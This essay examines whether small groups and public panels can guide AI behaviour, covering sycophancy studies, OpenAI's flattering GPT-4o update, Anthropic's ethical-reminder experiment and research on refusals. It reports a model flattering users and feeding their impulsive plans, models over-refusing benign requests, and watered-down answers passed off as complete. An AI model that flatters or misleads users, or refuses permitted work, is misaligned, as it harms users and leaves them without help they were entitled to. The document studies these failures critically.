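In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a model that either took their side or did not. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most discussed personal problems 12 times with a flattering, neutral or challenging model, and the rest had no model to talk to. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*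 (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions behave like a would-be friend, with jokes and displays of feeling, and others cold and formal.

| | What users liked | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, one conversation | Rated the flattering model's replies 9% higher in quality | Were 10% less willing to repair the quarrel |
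| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Felt better understood by the flattering model than by the neutral one | Rated their satisfaction with real social contact 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 with the neutral model |
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Found the friendly versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging at first, but only 4 points by the twentieth session | Felt sadder when conversations ended, with no measurable gain in emotional or social health |

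In all three experiments, the model people liked more did them no measurable good or left them slightly worse off. The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that liking a model is a poor guide to whether it helps. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions straight after the conversation and did not check who had been at fault in the quarrel or whether anyone later apologised. In the three-week experiment, users of the flattering model were a little less satisfied with their social lives but spent no less time with other people. Kirk and colleagues found no harm to health, on average, from the friendly versions.

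Kirk and colleagues' results pose the biggest problem for anyone planning a single focus group. A group that met after the first conversation would have overstated the friendly versions' lasting advantage nearly threefold. Over time, users came to like these versions less and the formal ones more, and a moderately friendly model appealed to them more than an extremely friendly one. About 23% of all participants came to like their model less while becoming sadder to part from it. These people might tell a focus group that the model was getting dull but still want to talk to it the next day.

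Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 228 people about what they wanted. Those asked about someone close to them valued emotional support far more highly than those asked about an AI. But when 500 others tried all three models without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. The two results may be compatible, since people can want comfort mainly from friends and still enjoy it from a machine. But a developer who had seen only the survey would probably have underestimated the demand for flattery.

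Developers have reason to consider what people say they want as well as what they choose. Someone who asks a chatbot to point out their mistakes, and then gives it top marks for praise, may still have meant the request. Similarly, smokers who ask their friends not to offer them cigarettes know that they would accept one. A calm discussion may reveal such wishes better than a rating made seconds after a compliment, although people also like to appear open to criticism in front of strangers. A developer could let participants choose a blunter model, have them use it for a month, and then ask them in private whether they want to keep it.

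Bringing the same group back after a few weeks is a cheap way to improve on a single session, because members can report boredom or irritation they didn't foresee. But they can't report an effect like the one on social satisfaction, because they don't know how satisfied they would have been with a different model. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes an experiment with about 390 people using each model.

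### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company had wanted its chatbot to be supportive, a trait few focus groups would oppose, but it acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that desirable qualities like this can have unintended side effects.

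OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. OpenAI had started to base part of the reward in training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, automated tests looked good and the small share of users who were given the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

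A developer therefore can't solve the problems of small groups just by collecting quick ratings from more users. The ratings measured whether people liked a reply, and people like flattery, so a larger trial would not have helped. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests the company required before a launch checked for it.

The expert testers did better than the ratings, but it is easy to give them too much credit. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. As with the angry Coke drinkers, we remember their doubts because of what happened next, and OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Their unease was still a good reason to delay the launch and look for the cause, which a test for sycophancy might have revealed. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests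 and to let qualitative judgments block a launch even when the metrics are good.

Another remedy is to let users choose among personalities. This would help people who find the default too chatty or too cold. It is less likely to protect people from flattery, because most participants who tried Ibrahim and colleagues' three models picked the flattering one.

### Anthropic's meetings with religious and cultural groups

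Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May 2026, describes discussions with members of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, including clergy and academics. Anthropic wanted to learn how good character forms and how it holds up under pressure. It hoped the answers might influence Claude's constitution and training, and the behaviours the company tests.

In one session, scholars who study neuroscience and the formation of character kept returning to the way other people help someone behave well. A mentor, or a recovering alcoholic's sponsor, can act as an outside conscience when a person is under pressure to betray their own values. Anthropic's staff wondered whether something similar would help a model, so they gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude used it at important moments, often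 just before an action with serious consequences, and often noted its own conflict of interest. Anthropic reports that Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests when the tool was part of how it made decisions.

This is a good use of a small group, because the group only had to supply a hypothesis for the experiment to test. The idea did not have to be representative or even likely to work. Another set of scholars might never have mentioned mentors, but that would not affect whether the tool improves Claude's behaviour.

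Anthropic's account of the experiment gives too little detail for outsiders to judge that evidence. It leaves out figures, the names of the tests, and how many times the researchers ran them. Anthropic promises more results and acknowledges that the researchers had not yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from stopping to reflect. They could find out by giving some copies of Claude a tool that returns an irrelevant sentence, such as a weather report. If those copies improved just as much, the pause would explain the result. A tool offering ethical reminders might also make Claude treat the task as a test, in which case the improvement might shrink in ordinary use.

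The experiment measures misbehaviour with Anthropic's own tests, so even a large, well-documented improvement could show only that an idea from the scholars helped Claude meet the company's standards, not that the scholars would endorse those standards.

### Experts or the public?

Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part, argues in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* for consulting religious thinkers, because people in religious traditions have been thinking for thousands of years about how to form moral people. Another participant makes a similar argument in an RNS opinion piece, *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026), which says that some of the oldest answers suit the most urgent questions about AI.

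Long experience is particularly valuable for questions about character. A member of the public who talks to a chatbot for an hour can say whether it was pleasant, but a rabbi or a teacher may have seen over decades what happens to people whose friends only ever praise them. They may also have worked out distinctions, such as that between comforting people and excusing them, that a focus group would have to come up with on the spot. They could still be wrong about chatbots, because they don't have decades of experience with them.

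The main objection is about who gets chosen. Green was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. In ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane argues that people who treat religion as a source of moral principles tend to favour faiths built around scripture, chiefly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. He argues that they also tend to distort religions whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. Anthropic had also met Hindus and Sikhs by the end of April, but ABC News notes that it has not listed all the traditions it consulted. Traditions also contradict one another, so a company that consults 15 of them about honesty still has to decide how to handle the conflicts.

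Who gets invited matters less when Anthropic only wants ideas to test. If it left out Buddhists, it may have missed some good ideas, but it can still test the idea about mentors fairly. The choice of guests matters much more if Anthropic cites the meetings as support for what it has written in Claude's constitution, because different guests might have supported something else.

Anthropic may also have influenced the participants. Elizabeth Dias of The New York Times interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers involved in the project for an article that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Many told her that they had arrived sceptical that AI models might have feelings or awareness. Some remained uneasy about the idea, but many left ready to take it seriously, and at least a few were converts. They may have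 been right to change their minds, but outsiders can't easily check what persuaded them, because Anthropic supplied the information and many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research. Deliberative polls guard against this problem by having outsiders review the briefings.

Participants were not always sure what the meetings were for. Green recalls that everyone at one session was keen to listen, but that there was also a question about what to do with the information afterwards. He believes Anthropic is sincere, but Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks it may be more useful to judge such companies by what they do, keeping their business incentives in mind. Outsiders can at least judge the ethical reminder tool, and they could do so properly if Anthropic published the results.

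Experts also can't say for users how a reply feels. If a panel of theologians proposed a way for Claude to criticise the candle shop kindly, Anthropic would still need to show a reply written that way to people who have put their savings into a business, ask them how it felt, and ask again a few months later.

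## Can small groups say where a model should refuse?

People can judge how a refusal sounds by reading it, but to judge whether the model should have refused, they also have to think about what someone could do with the answer and who else might ask for it. OpenAI has made the best-documented attempt to turn the public's judgements into rules about when a model should refuse.

### OpenAI's public input study

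OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries for *Collective alignment* (2025), roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants did not talk to one another and were not asked to read the Model Spec. Each person read 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. They could write in their own language but had to be able to read English.

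The researchers chose requests where reasonable people might disagree about the best reply. In one, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. For each request, the researchers generated three replies to reflect different opinions about how to answer, and added a fourth from GPT-4o.

OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, one of its reasoning models, and had it rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

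The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of replies, someone who ranked them at random would agree with the model half the time. OpenAI also warns that the ranking model had been trained on data about human preferences. The model may therefore have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people tend to like, regardless of the Spec. The researchers could check this by having the model rank the replies without the Spec. If it still agreed with people 75% of the time, the Spec would have added only five percentage points.

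The study also had only about 17 people, on average, judge each request. According to HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset*, 1,012 people made 18,384 evaluations of 1,078 requests. Researchers can pool many requests to show that people disagree with the Spec about political content in general, but a result for a single request is based on no more people than two or three focus groups would include.

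### From rankings to rules

The researchers tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations that conflicted with the Spec, and proposed new wording. The ranking model then ranked the replies again under the new wording, and the proposals that brought its rankings closer to people's went forward. In the other method, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote the proposals. A model then checked whether the participants' explanations supported, contradicted or did not mention the point of each proposal.

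The automated method can handle far more people, but only the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise when someone is hinting at suicide. In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models to respond supportively to such hints. In one example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, and the model should express concern and suggest a crisis line instead of naming a shop. It is unclear whether this rule came from the study.

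Both methods can misread people. The automated one depends on how the ranking model interprets the Spec, so a different model might select different wording. In the other, a researcher can read their own opinions into participants' explanations. OpenAI admits that it never showed participants the final proposals, so the wording may not match what they meant. The STELA participants did not get to approve the rules drawn from their remarks either. OpenAI had already come closer to such a check in pilot studies before February 2025, when it had around 1,000 people review proposed rules as well as the model's behaviour.

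OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. The more authority a rule had, the less likely they were to accept a change to it. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one change they accepted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content", which left some doubt about whether a model could write a speech for a named candidate. The new wording allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of which politician, party or campaign it concerns. The model still must not manipulate a person or group by exploiting their particular characteristics.

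OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals that would have changed what models refuse much more than the change to the political wording did. Many participants wanted models to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI rejected this because people could use it to target individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants also wanted models to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI did not oppose in principle, but it wanted to do more work on safeguards first.

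### A later round

In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which scored replies using ratings from the original study. Participants in that study had also rated six criteria for a good reply to each request, from −10 (avoid) to 10 (do), and could add their own. For the manager who did not want to hire women, participants wanted the model to warn about the legal penalties. Some criteria conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of men having several wives in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the Islamic context.

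To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new, rank new replies to 140 of the requests. When two replies had different scores, both returning and new participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the average ranking better, matching it on about 75% of pairs, as one would expect if people differ a good deal but their average is fairly steady.

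The criteria worked about as well for people who had no part in writing them, which is encouraging evidence of reliability. But each set of criteria applies to one request, and a developer needs rules for requests nobody has sent yet. The new participants also didn't check the wording of the Model Spec, so we don't know whether people would accept the rules OpenAI drew from their answers.

### How the sample replies shape the boundary

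People's opinions about refusals also depend on which replies they see. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how much the reply and the user's reason for asking affect those opinions. The study paired each of 20 innocent-sounding questions with a harmless motive and a malicious one. For "How do vaccines work?", the user was either a medical student researching an assignment or someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful.

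The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States. Each played the user in eight exchanges, with a malicious motive in half of them, and rated every reply on scales from 1 to 7, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. For some participants, the chatbot answered harmless users fully and refused malicious ones, and for the rest it did the opposite. When refusing, it could simply say no, give reasons, offer safer information, or give a partial answer that sounded cooperative but left out anything the user could act on.

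The table gives the average ratings, calculated from the researchers' regression results.

| Reply | Ethically appropriate | Satisfying | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.96 | 5.52 | 2.30 |
| Partial answer | 5.34 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with reasons | 4.51 | 2.84 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with safer information | 4.25 | 2.78 | 4.57 |
| Flat refusal | 3.60 | 2.07 | 5.15 |

Zheng and colleagues measured the importance of each factor with eta squared, the share of the total variation in ratings that the factor accounts for. In the ratings of ethical appropriateness, the type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation (eta squared = 0.219), and the user's motive accounted for 0.04% (eta squared = 0.0004).

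People can care why someone asks even though motive alone had an eta squared of only 0.0004, because that figure averages over all the replies and opposing effects can cancel out. The regression results imply that participants rated a flat refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when the user was malicious than when the user was harmless, and a full answer about 0.3 points less appropriate. Matching the reply to the motive, by answering harmless users and refusing malicious ones, had an eta squared of 0.013, which is over 30 times the figure for motive alone but still far below the figure for the reply.

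Participants rated a full answer as more appropriate than a flat refusal even when the user was malicious, by about 5.8 to 4.1. But the questions were mild. Explaining how vaccines work, for example, does little to help someone lie about them. Participants were also playing the person whom the chatbot refused, and might have judged it differently as bystanders. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would want a model to answer a question whose answer is dangerous in itself.

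Eta squared also depends on which replies the researchers include. Flat refusals, which said little more than "I can't answer that", must have produced much of the 0.219. Average appropriateness ratings for refusals with reasons and refusals with safer information differ by about a quarter of a point, so the type of reply would have seemed much less important if the researchers had compared only those two.

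A developer influences a focus group by choosing the sample replies. Suppose a moderator shows some parents a full answer and a flat refusal, and shows other parents the same full answer and a considerate partial one. The parents who saw the flat refusal will probably ask the model to refuse less, while the others may be content with the partial answer, even if all of them have the same opinion of the request. It would be better to show everyone several ways of answering and several ways of refusing.

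The moderator should also ask whether each reply is acceptable, because a ranking shows only which replies people prefer. In OpenAI's study, participants had to rank one of the four replies first even if they thought the model should have given none of them.

Partial answers may be popular partly because people don't notice what is missing. Participants rated partial answers only 1.3 points lower than full answers for complying with the request, while they rated flat refusals 4.2 points lower. Askell and colleagues consider it dishonest to pass off a watered-down answer as a full one, and tell Claude not to do it. A developer could tell participants what a partial answer left out and then have them rate it again.

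Small groups are better suited to helping with the wording of an open refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. Most of the models tended to justify their refusals on ethical grounds, often telling users that what they wanted was wrong. Li and colleagues worry that this could shame or provoke people who ask about sensitive subjects. A moderator could test this by showing such people a refusal that criticises the request and one that doesn't.

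### Who else is asking

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to find the current address of a school friend they lost touch with 20 years ago. The chatbot explains which public records and websites to search. A focus group of eight reads the exchange and everyone likes the reply, including one participant who has been meaning to look for an old friend too.

The developer has to consider everyone who might send a given message. If a million people send it and one in 10,000 is really looking for someone who is hiding from them, such as a former partner, the same helpful reply goes to 100 people who will misuse it. A random focus group of eight would include such a person less than 0.1% of the time, and that person would be very unlikely to admit it.

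The developer can't decide what the model should do from the 100 misuses alone. Refusing would disappoint 999,900 other people, and most of the 100 could find the same records with a search engine. If one in ten of the 100 succeeds only because of the reply, the developer has to weigh ten people being found by their pursuers against nearly a million people who want to see an old friend. The chatbot could instead offer to help write a letter that a mutual friend or the school could pass on. Most honest users would still have a good chance of reaching their friend, and someone in hiding could ignore the letter.

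A small group might think of the letter, and could say whether honest users would be happy with it. But its members have no way to estimate how many people ask, how many of them mean harm, or how much the reply helps those who do. The moderator could supply estimates and ask for a rule that covers all million users. That is a better question, but the group's answer would depend on the developer's numbers. If only one of the million users meant harm, the same group might sensibly choose the full answer. Developers don't know these rates well either, because people who plan to misuse an answer rarely say so.

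OpenAI gives this sort of reason for not simply adopting what its participants wanted. They judged replies one at a time and didn't have to consider how someone might use political persuasion on a large scale. A leaflet a model writes for young farmers looks like any other leaflet, but a campaign could use the model to write a million messages, each playing on a different person's fears.

A model usually can't tell honest users from dishonest ones, because it rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who merely asks, but refuse if the user wants to build one. If the intent is unclear and there is no other reason to refuse, the model should assume the best and help. It should never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to help.

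That approach is reasonable for the formula for a sphere's volume, which anyone can look up. It would be reckless for information that could help someone kill thousands of people, since a malicious user could get it simply by not mentioning the plan. Askell and colleagues therefore ask Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and to choose the best policy for the whole group. They accept that some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one user in a million would misuse them.

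### What professionals notice

Small groups are more useful when their members know something about the effects of a refusal that the developer doesn't. In 2023 Piotr Mirowski and colleagues at Google DeepMind held workshops with 20 professional comedians, some of them at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe. The comedians tried to write material with chatbots and then discussed the experience in focus groups. Many objected to the models' safety filters, which they thought left out minority groups and their perspectives. One said a model had refused to write a comic monologue about Asian women but would write one about a white man.

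The developer presumably wanted to protect Asian women from mockery, but the refusal also hindered comedians who wanted to write about them sympathetically, or about their own lives. One such report is enough reason to test for the problem, which the developer can do by sending the model pairs of requests that differ only in whom they mention. But comedians have a professional interest in being free to offend people, and they can't tell from a workshop how much abuse the filters prevent.

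Inyoung Cheong and colleagues (2024) held workshops in which 20 legal experts discussed realistic questions for a chatbot. The experts generally preferred that a model help users find the relevant information and the right questions to ask, without giving a verdict on their case. They also raised a problem few ordinary users would think of, which is that a conversation with a chatbot may lack the legal protection that a client's conversation with a lawyer normally has.

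The lawyers who wrote rules for Feng and colleagues drew a similar line between what users can do and what they should do, which suggests that other lawyers would often draw it too. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec had much the same rule, telling models to inform users about legal and medical matters but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. The lawyers' agreement is weaker evidence of what is best for users, because lawyers earn their living from giving such advice, and a tenant who faces eviction and can't afford a lawyer might prefer a chatbot's fallible opinion to none. A developer should also ask tenants what they think of the lawyers' rule.

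Clinicians can help grade requests by risk. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinical experts sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels, from very low to very high risk. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the very-low-risk questions and never to the very-high-risk ones. But the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the middle levels, where it is hardest to decide what a model should answer. The study tested 2025 models, but developers can use the same kind of scale to test new ones.

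Experts in the same profession may disagree about what a good reply would be. Kiana Jafari and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same scoring guide to rate a model's replies on mental health. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and about 0 if they agree no better than chance. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, well below what researchers normally accept for important decisions.

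The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a developer most needs their help. On one measure, they disagreed more than they would have by chance. Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from consistent but incompatible approaches, such as putting safety first or trying above all to keep the person engaged, rather than from carelessness. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is. But a developer who had asked only one of them would have gotten a clear answer and not known that a colleague would have contradicted it.

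Averaging psychiatrists' ratings would not resolve their disagreements. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a reply 1 out of 5 because it keeps the conversation going without mentioning a crisis line, and another gives it 5 for the same reason. The average of 3 makes the reply look mediocre, which neither believes. The developer would learn more by asking each what they think would happen to the user next. If they disagree about whether people call a crisis line when a chatbot suggests it, research could help. If they agree on the facts but differ over how much risk to accept for a helpful conversation, somebody has to make a value judgement.

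### Who decides about the risk?

If a group can't see the risks of a reply, the developer has to estimate them, and can then use those estimates as an excuse to override the public. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that OpenAI, not the people it surveyed, kept the final decision. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final version, but the public has no vote. One goal of the October 2025 Spec was to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. When the company rejects a popular proposal, outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether it is protecting the public or itself.

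The objection is stronger against OpenAI's decision to postpone erotica than against its decision to reject tailored political content. OpenAI rejected the political content because of a specific danger that participants had little reason to think of, and other people can debate how serious that danger is. For erotica, it said it needed more research and better safeguards. That may well have been true, but a company could use the same reason to delay almost anything indefinitely unless it also said what the safeguards had to achieve.

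Adopting whatever most participants prefer would still be a mistake. The people a reply endangers often don't benefit from it, like a former partner whose address a stalker wants. Participants might also change their minds after learning about a risk they hadn't known of, so following their original ranking would be a poor way to respect their wishes.

A developer can find out whether the participants would change their minds by showing them its evidence, letting them question its critics as well as its staff, and asking them again in private. If most of them drop the proposal, the developer is no longer overriding them. If they still want it, the developer may have good reasons to refuse, but it can't claim that the public hadn't understood the risk.

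OpenAI made its decisions easier to challenge by publishing the participants' answers and explaining why it had not adopted the two popular proposals. It could also publish its estimates of misuse and say what evidence would change its decisions. If some details would help people cause harm, it could share those details confidentially with independent evaluators.

Outsiders also need to watch what models do, because refusals can change without announcement. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked over time how often models from OpenAI and DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 topics. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing passages about abortion pills.

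Dai and colleagues could not tell from outside whether OpenAI had intended these changes, and few users ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia. But the same method would work with requests a developer had shown to a focus group. If the developer published those requests and the rule it adopted, anyone could send the requests to each new model and check whether it still followed the rule.
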